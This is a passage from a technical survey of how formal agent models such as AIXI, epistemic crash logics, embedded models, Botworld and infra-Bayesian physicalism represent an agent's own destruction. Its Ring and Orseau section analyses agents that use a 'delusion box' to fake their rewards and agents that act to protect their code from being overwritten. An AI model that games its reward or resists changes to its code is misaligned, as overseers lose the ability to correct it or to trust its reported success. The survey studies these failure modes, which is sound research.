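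The example also shows why the outcome space must include finite strings. Extending $\nu$ to sets of infinite strings alone gives odd results. The set of all infinite strings gets the value 1, because every infinite string continues the empty one. Removing a single string from that set lowers the value to 1/2, although that string has probability zero under $P$. Including the empty string as a separate outcome resolves this, because the missing 1/2 is assigned to it.

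For an agent, the strings are histories. A fixed policy and the environment together determine a semimeasure on histories, and the theorem applies to it. The stream that stops after the third cycle is then an ordinary outcome. If the policy releases the weight in cycle 4, that outcome has probability 0.95 given the first three cycles.

### The missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the missing probability can be the probability of stopping, but they do not think it has to be. An agent can use a program to predict the percept stream without believing that the world is that program. A weather model that runs for ten simulated days gives no forecast for the eleventh, but that is no reason to think the weather will end. Similarly, when a program in AIXI's class stops producing output, the agent may conclude only that this program makes no further predictions. The missing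 probability then measures how much of the agent's prediction is absent.

The theory of *imprecise probability* represents such ignorance by a set of probability measures, called a *credal set*, rather than the single measure of ordinary Bayesian theory. Wyeth and Hutter associate a semimeasure $\nu$ with a credal set called its *core*, which contains every probability measure $p$ on infinite strings with $p(A) \ge \nu(A)$ for every event $A$. Each member keeps all the probability that $\nu$ assigns and distributes the loss at each string among that string's infinite continuations, in any proportions.

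In Example 8, half the probability can be assigned to any strings. The probability that the first symbol is 0 is 3/4 under a member of the core that assigns this half to strings beginning with 0, and 1/4 under one that assigns it to strings beginning with 1. A third member assigns the entire half to the string 000... For the arm, the probability of a 1 after "release" could be anything from 0.02 to 0.97. An agent with such a set of distributions needs an additional rule for choosing actions. Wyeth and Hutter study one based on the Choquet integral, which evaluates each policy by the member least favourable to it.

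Every member of the core is a measure on infinite strings, so on this reading the percept stream never ends. This makes the first premise of the anvil argument, that every outcome is an endless string of percepts, true again. Anyone who uses the semimeasure loss to argue that AIXI can represent its own death therefore has to defend the death interpretation first.

There is little evidence for interpreting the loss as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter call this the mainstream view but write that they are "not aware of strong arguments" that the two tend to coincide. Wyeth says in *AIXI with general utility functions*, a short post introducing the paper, that he doesn't think anyone has sufficiently justified the view. Leike and Hutter informally describe the environment as having "ended" when no percept comes, but their proofs don't depend on this description. Solomonoff (2008), in *The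 probability of "undefined" (non-converging) output in generating the universal probability distribution*, uses the more neutral word "undefined" and treats the loss as the probability that a machine running on random input never generates the next symbol.

The loss in AIXI's mixture can also be a poor measure of danger. A short program may predict a thousand percepts correctly and then enter an infinite loop for reasons unrelated to weights or computers. It adds to the loss at that point even if the agent is safe, so the loss can be high when there is no danger. A program that simulates the crushed computer in detail may go on printing 0s and add nothing, so the loss can be low even when the danger is great.

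This objection is much weaker when the modeller writes the environment by hand. In the toy case, the 0.95 follows "release" because we decided that a falling weight breaks the computer and that a broken computer receives nothing. We therefore stipulated that the loss is the probability of death. The dispute is mainly about agents like AIXI, whose losses come from a mixture of programs that nobody chose for this purpose.

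### Normalisation

If the missing probability is only a gap in the predictions, it is tempting to fill it in. *Normalisation* does so by rescaling the probabilities of the next symbol until they sum to one. The usual version, due to Solomonoff, sets $\nu_{\text{norm}}$ to 1 for the empty string and then proceeds symbol by symbol:

$$\nu_{\text{norm}}(xb) \;=\; \nu_{\text{norm}}(x) \cdot \frac{\nu(xb)}{\sum_{c} \nu(xc)},$$

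where $c$ runs over all symbols that could follow $x$. For the string with continuations of probability 0.2 each, the fraction is 0.2/0.4, so each symbol now follows with probability 1/2. In terms of Solomonoff's random machine, we look only at the runs that do print a next symbol and compare how many print a 0 with how many print a 1.

The fractions for all the symbols that could follow $x$ add up to 1, so the loss is zero at every string. Normalisation therefore removes the stopping event from the model. Martin and colleagues classify every normalised environment as "safe", meaning that the probability of death is zero after every history. For the arm, the probabilities 0.02 and 0.03 become 0.4 and 0.6. The agent now assigns probability 1 to receiving another percept if it releases the weight, and probability 0.4 to seeing the weight still in view. The value of releasing the weight and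 raising the arm ever after rises twentyfold, from about 0.004 to about 0.08. Holding on is still better, at 0.1125, but only because of the particular reward used in this example.

The half of the probability that is missing in Example 8 can therefore mean three different things.

| Treatment of the missing half | Probability that no symbol ever comes | Probability that the first symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|
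| chance of stopping | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| ignorance | 0 | anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4 |
| normalised | 0 | 1/2 |

The model keeps the possibility of destruction only if the modeller adds the death-state to the environment before normalising. The probabilities then already sum to one, so normalising changes nothing. If the modeller normalises first, no missing probability is left to assign to the death-percept. Normalisation is also undefined when an action leads to certain death, because every continuation has probability zero and the formula divides zero by zero. AIXI's mixture avoids this problem because some program in the class always continues.

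Wyeth and Hutter don't regard Solomonoff's version as the only sensible way to redistribute the loss, and they leave open the search for a better-justified one. Leike and Hutter discuss a more drastic alternative, the *measure mixture*, which leaves out every program that will ever stop producing output. Suppose four equally weighted groups of programs each output a next symbol. Two groups output 0 and two output 1, but one of the groups that output 0 stops a step later. Normalisation counts all four groups and gives 0 a probability of 1/2. The measure mixture leaves out the group that stops and, after rescaling, gives 0 a probability of 1/3. The measure mixture is also harder to compute. An algorithm can approach the normalised prior through successive approximations, but Leike and Hutter report that no algorithm can do this for the measure mixture. Under either method, the agent is certain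 that its percepts will continue.

### What a stopped history leaves out

Under the death interpretation, an unnormalised semimeasure contains an event that could represent destruction. But that event is only the end of the data, so Bensinger's complaint about halting programs also applies to it.

Martin and colleagues argue from their theorem that an agent can reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it. This is right for the choice between "raise" and "release", provided that the environment already has the right losses after each action. But the definition doesn't specify where the losses should be. A semimeasure that loses 0.95 after a harmless "lower" and nothing after "release" also satisfies it. If somebody replaces the weight with a hammer, the modeller has to set new losses for every history in which the hammer appears, because the old losses contain no information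 about what breaks a computer.

A stopped history can omit even the fatal action. Wyeth and Hutter build histories out of complete cycles, each an action and the percept that follows it. If no percept follows "release" in cycle 4, that cycle is incomplete, and the outcome records only the first three. A policy that raised the arm in cycle 4 and thereby shorted a wire would produce the same history, so a utility function on these outcomes would have to assign both accidents the same value. Wyeth and Hutter's framework also allows policies that sometimes return no action. If the policy fails to act in cycle 4, the outcome is again the same three cycles, although a computer that can no longer produce an action is arguably closer to a crushed machine than an environment that returns no percept. A modeller who needs these distinctions can let a stopped history end in an action, a form that Martin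 and colleagues already include in their definition of a history. The history would then show that the agent had released the weight, but not what the weight hit.

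## Representing crashed computers in the logic of knowledge

A stopped history contains only what one agent did and received, so it cannot show one computer failing while others keep running. Engineers who build systems from many computers need a model that shows this, because any of the computers may fail partway through a joint task. In their *crash model*, a processor follows its program correctly up to some point and then takes no further steps. It sends no warning, and the other processors simply stop receiving messages from it.

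The model describes all the processors at once. A *global state* consists of each processor's *local state* (roughly, the contents of its memory) and anything else that matters, such as messages in transit. A *run* is a sequence of global states. Theorists represent a crash either in the run or in the global state. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, define a processor as faulty in a run if it takes only finitely many steps. *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange (Extended Abstract)* (2025) includes the pattern of crashes in the global state, as part of the environment. Either way, which processor has crashed can be read from the whole model, but each processor has access only to its own local state.

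### Crashed or slow

Suppose processor $a$ sends a question to processor $b$ and waits. In one run, $b$ crashes before answering. In another, $b$ is slow, and its answer arrives at $a$'s thousandth step. For the first 999 steps, $a$'s local state is the same in both runs, so any program on $a$ must do the same thing in both until then. Waiting longer does not help, because however long $a$ waits, there is a run in which the answer takes longer.

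The argument needs three assumptions, all of which Fischer and colleagues state: nothing limits how slow a processor or a message can be, the processors have no synchronised clocks, and no device detects crashes. A processor therefore cannot tell from another's silence whether it has crashed or is just slow. In the problem Fischer and colleagues study, each processor starts with a 0 or a 1, and the working processors must all settle on the same value. Both values must be possible outcomes, which rules out the trivial protocol of always choosing 0. They prove that, under these assumptions, no protocol can guarantee a decision if even one processor may crash.

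The proof first shows that, for some starting values, the outcome is still open. Suppose instead that the starting values alone always fixed the outcome. Some combinations of values would lead to 0 and others to 1. We can turn a combination of the first kind into one of the second by changing one processor's value at a time, so at some point changing a single value, say $p$'s, must flip the outcome. But $p$ may crash before its first step. The others must then decide having received nothing from $p$, so they can reach the same decision whichever value it had, which contradicts the assumption. The rest of the proof shows that an unlucky order of steps and deliveries can keep the outcome open for ever. In the run that Fischer and colleagues construct, every processor keeps working and every message arrives, but the protocol still fails because it has to allow for a crash.

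The same paper contains a protocol that always reaches agreement under different assumptions, namely that a majority of the processors are working at the start and none crashes later. A shared clock also helps, because it lets processors detect some crashes. Goubault, Ledent and Rajsbaum (2021), in *A Simplicial Model for KB4_n*, discuss *synchronous* systems, in which every processor sends a message to all the others in each round and a global clock marks the round's end. If a message hasn't arrived by then, its sender has crashed. In their example with three processors, $b$ may crash after sending its message to $a$ but before sending one to $c$. Then $c$ knows that $b$ has crashed, because $b$'s message is missing. But $a$ can't tell, because it has received a message from everyone and its local state would be the same if $b$ had finished sending.

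### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

Logicians describe such differences with *possible worlds*. A world is a complete way things might be, here a global state. For each agent $a$, the relation $w \sim_a w'$ means that in world $w$ the agent cannot rule out $w'$. The agent *knows* a statement $\varphi$ in $w$, written $K_a\varphi$, if $\varphi$ is true in every world it cannot rule out there. It *considers $\varphi$ possible*, written $\hat K_a\varphi$, if $\varphi$ is true in at least one of those worlds. In this sense, a processor knows whatever its local state guarantees, even if it has no beliefs.

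The standard logic, S5, makes each relation reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Reflexivity means no agent ever rules out the actual world, so whatever an agent knows is true.

Goubault and colleagues keep symmetry and transitivity but drop reflexivity. In their models, agent $a$ is *alive* in $w$ if $w \sim_a w$, and dead otherwise. A dead agent has no accessible worlds. If it had one, so that $w \sim_a w'$, symmetry would give $w' \sim_a w$, and transitivity would give $w \sim_a w$, which would make it alive. The resulting logic is KB4$_n$, where $n$ is the number of agents. It can express "$a$ is dead" without a new symbol, as $K_a\,\text{false}$, or "$a$ knows a contradiction". No world makes a contradiction true, so an agent can know one only if it has no accessible worlds.

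Three facts follow in a few lines.

- *A live agent knows that it is alive.* Suppose $w \sim_a w$, and take any $w'$ with $w \sim_a w'$. Symmetry gives $w' \sim_a w$, and transitivity gives $w' \sim_a w'$. So $a$ is alive in every world it cannot rule out.
- *A dead agent "knows" everything.* Knowing $\varphi$ requires $\varphi$ to be true in every accessible world. If there are none, the requirement holds for any $\varphi$ and also for its negation.
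- *An agent can consider another agent dead.* The conditions on $\sim_a$ do not mention $b$, so $a$'s accessible worlds may include one in which $b$ has none.

### Two processors and three worlds

Let $a$ and $b$ be two processors without clocks, at most one of which has crashed. Neither has heard from the other.

| World | Alive | Worlds $a$ cannot rule out | Worlds $b$ cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
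| $w_1$ | both | $w_1$, $w_2$ | $w_1$, $w_3$ |
| $w_2$ | only $a$ | $w_1$, $w_2$ | none |
| $w_3$ | only $b$ | none | $w_1$, $w_3$ |

In $w_1$, processor $a$ considers it possible that $b$ is dead, because $a$ cannot rule out $w_2$, where $b$ is dead. In $w_2$, $a$ doesn't know that $b$ is dead, because it cannot rule out $w_1$. If a clock showed $a$ that $b$'s message was overdue, $a$ could rule out $w_1$ and would know that $b$ was dead. The world in which $a$ itself is dead, $w_3$, is not in $a$'s column, and further evidence could not add it, because evidence only removes worlds.

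The example also shows a disagreement about statements concerning dead agents. Let $p_b$ be the statement that $b$'s starting value is 1, which is true in $w_1$. Goubault and colleagues require every statement to be true or false in every world, so the modeller must choose a truth value for $p_b$ in $w_2$. They would make it true if $b$ had sent its value to $a$ before crashing, because $a$ then knows the value. If $b$ crashed before sending anything, they leave the value out, and $a$ does not know $p_b$.

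Van Ditmarsch and Kuznets (2021), in *Wanted Dead or Alive*, treat $p_b$ as undefined in $w_2$, along with any statement about what $b$ knows there. In their sense, an agent knows a statement if it is defined in at least one accessible world and true in every accessible world where it is defined. So $a$ knows $p_b$ in both $w_1$ and $w_2$. They describe this knowledge as "as far as I know", since $a$ may later learn that $b$ was dead all along. Under their semantics, a dead agent does not know everything, but their language cannot express that an agent is dead. Bílková, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation for Impure Simplicial Complexes*, later added basic statements that express this, after showing that the language without them was too weak to support a reasonable standard test of when two models are equivalent.

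In *Impure Simplicial Complex and Term-Modal Logic with Assignment Operators*, Yang (2025) objects to both treatments. He finds it absurd that a dead agent should know a contradiction, and he finds the three-valued logic technically awkward. His own language requires a speaker to settle whether an agent is alive before saying what it knows. "$a$ knows that $b$ knows $p_b$" must therefore become either "$a$ knows that *if* $b$ is alive, $b$ knows $p_b$", which is true in $w_1$, or "$a$ knows that $b$ *is* alive and knows $p_b$", which is false there.

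The oddity that troubles Yang seems harmless when modelling destruction, because a crashed processor takes no steps and so nothing it vacuously "knows" can affect an action. Being able to write "$a$ is dead" matters more, and the two-valued logic allows this from the start. In any case, the dispute is about which sentences have truth values. Van Ditmarsch and Kuznets use the same kind of relation as Goubault and colleagues, so $w_3$ is missing from $a$'s column on either account.

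The three worlds form a model of KB4$_n$, but not one of the *simplicial models* in the 2021 paper's title. In a simplicial model, each local state is a point, and each world is the shape that joins the points of its live agents, such as a line for two agents or a triangle for three. Here $w_1$ is a line from $a$'s point to $b$'s. Since $a$ has the same local state in $w_2$, that world is just one end of the line, and the 2021 definition does not count part of a larger shape as a separate world. As a result, the last surviving agent always knows every truth in these models. That is wrong for processors without clocks, where the last survivor may be unable to tell that the others have crashed. Van Ditmarsch and Kuznets encountered this problem and did not know how to draw such a case. *Simplicial Models for the Epistemic Logic of Faulty Agents* (2023) relaxes the 2021 condition so that it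 applies only to worlds with the same live agents. In *A categorical and logical framework for iterated protocols*, Goubault, Kniazev and colleagues (2025) count every part of a shape as a world, so a single line and its two ends give exactly the three worlds in the table.

### Present death and future death

In these logics, an agent never considers it possible that it is currently dead, but it can consider it possible that another agent is. The formula $\hat K_a\,\text{dead}(a)$ is false in every world because $a$ is alive in all its accessible worlds if it is alive, and has no accessible worlds if it is dead.

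The same result holds when dead agents have accessible worlds. Goubault and colleagues describe an older approach, due to Dwork and Moses, that keeps the standard logic and gives each crashed processor a special local state called "fail", similar to the death-state of the previous section. A crashed processor then has accessible worlds, in all of which it has failed. A working processor still rules out its own failure, because its local state is not "fail".

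The exclusion depends on the crash changing the processor's local state, which it does not do in Fischer and colleagues' model. A processor that has taken its last step has the same memory as one that is about to take another. If we call a processor dead once it has taken its last step, its local state no longer rules out that it is dead, and the first of the three facts fails. This does not affect decisions, because making a decision is itself a step. An agent choosing an action can therefore safely assume that its machine is running.

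The claim that an agent "cannot conceive of its own death" is true if it is about the present, but that does not stop the agent from representing its future destruction. An agent deciding whether to drop a weight on its machine needs to consider a world in which it is alive now and dead afterwards, and the three-world example does not represent later times.

To represent time, let each world be a run at a particular time. Agent $a$ cannot tell two runs apart at that time if it is alive and has the same local state in both. Add an operator $X$, where $X\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true one step later in the same run. Consider two runs of the arm, "hit" and "miss", that are identical until the weight is released. The weight then crushes the machine in "hit" and lands beside it in "miss".

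| Run and time | Is the agent alive? | Runs it cannot rule out at that time |
|---|---|---|
| hit, before the release | yes | hit, miss |
| miss, before the release | yes | hit, miss |
| hit, after the release | no | none |
| miss, after the release | yes | miss |

Before the release, the agent considers it possible that it will be dead at the next step, so $\hat K_a X\,\text{dead}(a)$ is true in both runs. Reversing the operators gives $X \hat K_a\,\text{dead}(a)$, which means that at the next step the agent will consider it possible that it is dead. This formula is false in both runs. An agent can therefore take its future death into account without ever being able to consider itself possibly dead.

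*Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus*, a recent paper, supplies parts of this. Like the table, it evaluates statements at a run and a time. Its global state encodes the crash pattern from the beginning, so a statement such as "$a$ crashes in round 5" could already be true in round 4, when $a$ is still running and may be unable to rule it out. The paper uses this structure for a different purpose, to study how quickly processors can reach agreement.

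The 2025 logic of Goubault and colleagues has operators for "next", "always" and "eventually" as well as the abbreviation for "dead", but a live agent in it cannot consider its own later death possible. Its rule for "next" links each world only to later worlds with the same live agents, so no world in which $b$ is alive has a successor in which $b$ is dead. If $b$ crashes in the second round, the resulting world is the successor of a first-round world from which $b$ was already missing. To allow a live agent to consider its later death possible, the rule would have to let a world lead to worlds with fewer live agents. *Unbelievably Complex* (2026) presents a logic of belief for the same kind of models, but its language cannot express that an agent is alive or dead, and it has no operators for change.

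## Representing the machine as part of the modelled world

An *embedded model* describes a whole world, including the agent's machine, so it can include a weight and a law by which falling weights break circuits. Stopped histories and the logic of crashes include neither. A stopped history contains no computer, and the logic of crashes represents a dead processor only as an agent with no accessible worlds.

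A model that represents the agent's machine as part of the world needs world states and laws that take one state to the next. It also needs a description of the machine, so that each state specifies whether the machine is intact and what its memory contains. Finally, it needs a bridge rule that specifies which physical states count as the agent's percepts. Bensinger calls this rule a *bridge hypothesis* when the agent treats it as an uncertain belief that evidence can change.

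For the arm, a state might record where the weight is and whether the computer is whole. The bridge rule could be that if the computer is whole, the percept is the bit in its input register, and otherwise there is no percept.

| World state after "release" | Probability | Percept |
|---|---|---|
| weight still in the grip, computer whole | 0.02 | 1 |
| weight on the floor, computer whole | 0.03 | 0 |
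| weight on top of a crushed computer | 0.95 | none |

The percepts and probabilities are the same as in the stopped-history model, but the modeller no longer has to write in the missing 0.95 by hand, because it follows from the law about falling weights and the bridge rule. If somebody replaces the weight with a hammer, the modeller adds a law about hammers and changes nothing else. "Machine destroyed" is now an ordinary state of the world, like "weight on the floor", and a utility function can assign it any value. To allow for a backup, the modeller adds a second computer to the states and has the bridge rule read the register of whichever computer is running the agent.

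### Learning the bridge rule or assuming it

The choice of bridge rule can determine whether a model contains destruction. Cai, the agent that believes it is the black middle tile of a three-by-three grid, has two hypotheses that fit every colour it has seen. The first, described in an earlier section, has a simple bridge and complicated laws, one of which can turn a black tile white. The second hypothesis in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* moves the complication into the bridge, so that a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black. The only law is then that adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes. Cai's own tile can therefore turn white under the first hypothesis but not under the second.

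Bensinger concludes that an agent has to weigh the complexity of the bridge against the complexity of the physics. If the agent allows any bridge, however elaborate, it can believe that the universe is a single apricot and that each of the apricot's atoms has a separate link to some complex experience. If it accepts only a very simple bridge, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own mental states.

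Designers could avoid this problem by building in one bridge rule as an axiom. Bensinger objects that designers are not certain how percepts arise from physics, and that the hardware may change. For example, if an engineer fits a second camera, the axiom becomes wrong.

Learning the rule also has a drawback for representing destruction, because no percept can distinguish "the percept is the voltage at this pin" from "the percept is the voltage at this pin while the processor is running". The first rule is shorter, so a simplicity prior favours it, and a modeller who wants the second may have to specify it by hand.

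### Botworld

In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released *Botworld*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein's toy environment for studying agents that modify themselves. It is a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that change together according to fixed laws. The cells hold robots and items, and each robot carries a simple computer whose program and memory are part of the grid's state. Robots can move, carry items, read one another's programs and dismantle one another. When one robot dismantles another, the next state of the grid has one robot fewer.

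Soares explains in *Exploring Botworld* that he and Fallenstein wanted concrete games for studying how a given agent handles an awkward situation. One game, from the online discussion of Botworld, rewards a robot for erasing its own program. The player's robot starts in the left-hand cell, and a second robot, holding a valuable item, starts in the right-hand cell. The player wants the second robot to end up on the left. The second robot will move there only after it has read a visitor's program and found it to be the smallest possible program that never acts. The player's robot therefore wins by moving right and overwriting its own program with that one.

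AIXI evaluates only streams of outputs, so it cannot distinguish "I output nothing from now on" from "my program becomes one that outputs nothing". It would go right and fall silent with its old program intact, and the second robot would stay where it was. One commenter replied that AIXI learns, so it would drop any hypothesis that had predicted a reward for silence. That is true, but dropping the hypothesis doesn't give AIXI an output that rewrites its program. The example depends on the robot having no such output. If the robot had a command for overwriting itself, AIXI could learn that the command leads to reward, as with any other action.

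### When the environment can overwrite the agent's code

An agent also needs some way to take the vulnerability of its program into account when it chooses. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), start from AIXI and put the agent's program inside the environment, which can read it and rewrite it. In each cycle, the environment returns an observation $o$ together with a program $c$, and an external device runs $c$ to get the next action. The value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ is

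$$v(h,a) \;=\; \sum_{o,\,c} \rho(o,c \mid ha)\,\bigl[\,w\,u(h') + v(h',\,c(h'))\,\bigr],$$

where $\rho$ gives the agent's probabilities, $u$ is its utility function, $w$ is the weight it gives to that moment in time, and $h'$ is the history extended by $a$, $o$ and $c$.

This agent differs from AIXI in the last term. AIXI would use the best action available after $h'$, because it assumes that it will still be choosing. Ring and Orseau use $c(h')$, the action returned by whatever program the environment has left in place. Bensinger complained that none of AIXI's hypotheses could represent the choice of action as an event inside the world. In Ring and Orseau's equation, the choice depends on a program that the world can change.

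Ring and Orseau also give the agent a *delusion box*, a device that lets it alter its own inputs. For the arm, the box could be a programmable circuit between the camera and the computer. They compare four agents that differ in what they value and how they weight time, first with only the delusion box and then with the risk of overwriting added.

| Agent | Source of utility | With a delusion box | If the environment can also overwrite its code |
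|---|---|---|---|
| reinforcement-learning | the reward in each percept | sets its reward to the maximum | acts only to keep its code intact, in the special case they analyse |
| goal-seeking | reaching a goal, once | fakes the observations that count as success | finds a safe place to use the box, or pursues the real goal if that is not too dangerous |
| prediction-seeking | each correct prediction | feeds itself a predictable sequence | protects its code, but the box blinds it to threats |
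| knowledge-seeking | ruling out as many hypotheses as possible | does not use the box consistently, because it learns too little from it | protects its code so that it can go on learning |

Let $P$ be the probability the first agent assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and the agent leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, assuming the maximum reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, if not sooner. If the arm averages 0.9 per cycle without the box, this threshold is about 91 per cent. The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence, because it halves the value of success with every step of delay. If the real goal takes ten actions and the box can fake it in three observations, a probability of $2^{-7}$, less than 1 per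 cent, is enough.

Ring and Orseau define a fifth agent, the *survival agent*, to see what the threat of overwriting changes. Its utility is 1 while its code is the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that, under certain conditions, a reinforcement-learning agent that knows its environment behaves exactly like the survival agent. The main condition is that the environment can replace the agent's code with only one alternative, a "simpleton" that sets the box to output 0 forever. The agent uses the box to get a reward of 1 every time while its original code runs, and the reward is always 0 once the simpleton runs, so its reward always equals the survival agent's utility.

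That result depends on the simpleton being bad at earning reward. Suppose the arm's agent gains 1 whenever the weight is *out* of view, and the accident replaces its code with a program that always returns "lower". That program earns the full reward forever, so under the equation the agent has no reason to protect its code. An agent whose utility depends only on percepts can therefore represent the overwriting of its code and still be indifferent to it.

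An agent that cares about survival may become too cautious. For example, an environment might delete the survival agent's program for one cycle whenever the agent takes action 0, and then restore it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it won't find out if the danger later disappears.

Ring and Orseau present most of this as informal arguments. Their model still has one indestructible part, the infinitely fast external device that runs the code. Because this device lies outside the environment, a falling weight can wipe the program but can't break the device.

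### Space-time embedded intelligence

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the external device and let the environment itself compute the agent. They do this in two stages. A *space-embedded* agent has its code and memory in the environment, but an outside oracle still runs the code. In each step, the agent proposes its next program and the environment returns the program it actually gets. For a *space-time-embedded* agent, the environment also does the computing. Separate actions and observations are then unnecessary, since the environment can write anything it likes into the agent's memory and read anything from it. The definition reduces to

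$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- $\pi_t$ is the agent at step $t$, which means the complete contents of the part of the world it occupies, program and memory together. $\Pi$ is the set of everything those contents could be.
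- $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the environment produces those contents, given all the earlier ones.
- $\gamma_t$ is the discount for step $t$.
- $u(\pi_{1:t})$ is the utility of the sequence so far.
- $V(\pi_{1:t})$ is the value of everything that comes later, calculated in the same way.
- $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of starting programs at most $\tilde l$ bits long. Without this limit, the best starting program might be infinitely long.

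Some values of $\pi_t$ represent a destroyed computer. In the toy case, let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the computer's memory. If the program makes the arm release the weight at step 4, then $\rho$ assigns a probability of 0.95 to step-5 contents that are blank or scrambled and will never compute anything again. The function $u$ assigns a utility to a sequence with such contents as it does to any other. The sum continues past the accident, so nobody needs to add a death-state or a rule for missing percepts.

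The maximisation appears only once, outside the recursion. Programmers choose $\pi_1$, and from then on the laws of the environment determine everything, including what the agent "decides". A program that drops a weight on its own computer has a value like any other starting program, so the anvil problem becomes a comparison between starting programs. The equation resolves this comparison as long as $\rho$ models falling weights correctly.

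Orseau and Ring illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. The agent is a block of cells containing a pattern they call its heart, which passing gliders can destroy. The utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Suppose one starting program stays still and its heart survives each step with probability 0.9, while another dodges gliders and its heart survives each step with probability 0.99. If $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, a program with per-step survival probability $p$ has the value $\sum_t (p/2)^t = p/(2-p)$, which is about 0.82 for the first program and 0.98 for the second. With a different utility function, such as the number of live cells in the whole grid, the best program might soon destroy itself in a spreading burst of cells.

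The equation doesn't specify which contents count as dead. Orseau and Ring leave that question open because the answer depends on where the agent ends and the environment begins. They warn that $\pi_t$ may be only a window onto part of the world. If a heart drifts undamaged out of its original cells, a modeller who watches only those cells would record it as destroyed.

The equation also assumes $\rho$ is given, and Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the framework has no formula for working out $\rho$ from observations, because it doesn't assume that the agent observes anything. The framework therefore needs no bridge rule, but it also doesn't explain how an agent could learn that weights break computers.

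Orseau and Ring avoid problems of self-reference by ranking programs from the outside. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that must itself reason about its future versions as parts of the environment. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), simple approaches based on formal logic can let such an agent put off an important task forever, because at each step it trusts its successor to do it. Approaches that avoid this can leave the agent unable to justify even obviously safe changes to itself.

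### An updateless agent and the loss of dependence

In early 2014, several readers of Bensinger's posts argued that *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai had proposed some years earlier, had already solved the problem. An updateless agent chooses the complete mapping from possible inputs to outputs that has the best consequences across all the universes it considers possible. It doesn't revise its probabilities as percepts arrive.

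The proposal treats the agent's decision as a mathematical fact, and mathematical facts have physical consequences. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, implies that no computer searching for positive whole numbers with $a^n + b^n = c^n$ and $n > 2$ will find any. The output of a given algorithm on a given input is also a mathematical fact, and it has consequences wherever a physical system runs that algorithm. The agent therefore searches its model of each universe for structures that logically depend on its own output. It predicts what would happen in each universe for each possible output, then picks the output it prefers.

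One commenter applied this to the anvil. When the agent considers outputs that would drop an anvil on its computer, it predicts the loss of much of the structure that depends on it, so it gives those outputs low utility unless its preferences are very strange. An output that builds a faster copy of the agent has the opposite effect, because more of the world would then depend on the agent's later outputs.

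In the toy case, as long as the computer is intact, the arm's movement in cycle 5 depends on what the algorithm returns for the history up to then. Once the weight has crushed the computer, the arm stays still whatever the algorithm would have returned. Destruction is thus the point after which nothing physical varies with the algorithm's output. This definition also gives the right answer for a computer with a backup, because the restored host still depends on the algorithm. It addresses Bensinger's doubt about AIXI's caution too, because the agent would be losing its algorithm's only means of affecting that world, not just a tool.

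Yudkowsky agreed that the theory might answer part of the question but did not accept it as a full solution. Its equation, as he wrote it, still maximises over mappings from sensory sequences to actions, so what counts as a sensory input must already be defined. He asked how the mapping should change when someone adds a sensor, and suggested that an embedded agent should be able to treat any event in its memory as an observation. A defender replied that a pre-processor could encode all sensory data in one digital format, and saw no need to handle agents without a fixed input boundary. Yudkowsky also asked which prior over universes the agent should use, how it could reason about objects without simulating every atom, and how it could modify itself given that it is made of parts.

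Yudkowsky's most important question about destruction was how the agent identifies the processes in a universe that are computing the same thing as itself. The account of the anvil assumes an answer, because an agent that can't find its own computer in the model can't notice that the computer has stopped. Defenders argued that any general AI would have to solve this problem anyway, since it must be able to recognise, for example, a machine that is searching for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem. Yudkowsky replied that he doesn't count reducing one unsolved problem to another as a solution. The proposal seems to define destruction well, but it replaces the rule linking physical states to percepts with an equally difficult rule linking physical processes to computations.

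### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel later proposed a formal rule of this second kind. It builds on *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a hypothesis can be a credal set. In AXRP's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says that infra-Bayesianism is meant for analysing learning agents when the true environment may lie outside their hypothesis class.

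In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021), a hypothesis jointly describes the results of computations and the state of the physical world. Different hypotheses may describe physical states in different terms, such as particles or fields. An operation called the *bridge transform* then determines which computations the physical world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program if its physical state carries information about the program's result. If the agent is already certain that 2 + 2 = 4, every possible world agrees with that result, and the transform would count the sum as running everywhere. The question of which programs are running therefore makes sense only if the agent leaves their results open, which a credal set allows and a single probability distribution does not.

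The agent's utility depends on physical facts only through which computations run and what their results are. The agent's own policy is a family of such computations, one for each history it might receive. In the toy case, if the weight falls in cycle 4 and nothing else ever computes the policy, the world runs the policy only on the histories up to that point. The model represents the destruction of the machine as the absence of the later computations. If a backup runs them instead, the same computations take place, and the loss of the first computer makes no difference by itself. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes the general principle that whether something exists depends on whether a certain computation takes place anywhere in the universe in any way.

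The original framework requires the utility function to satisfy a *monotonicity condition*. In simplified form, if one world runs all the computations that another runs, with the same results, plus some extra ones, its utility must be at least as high.

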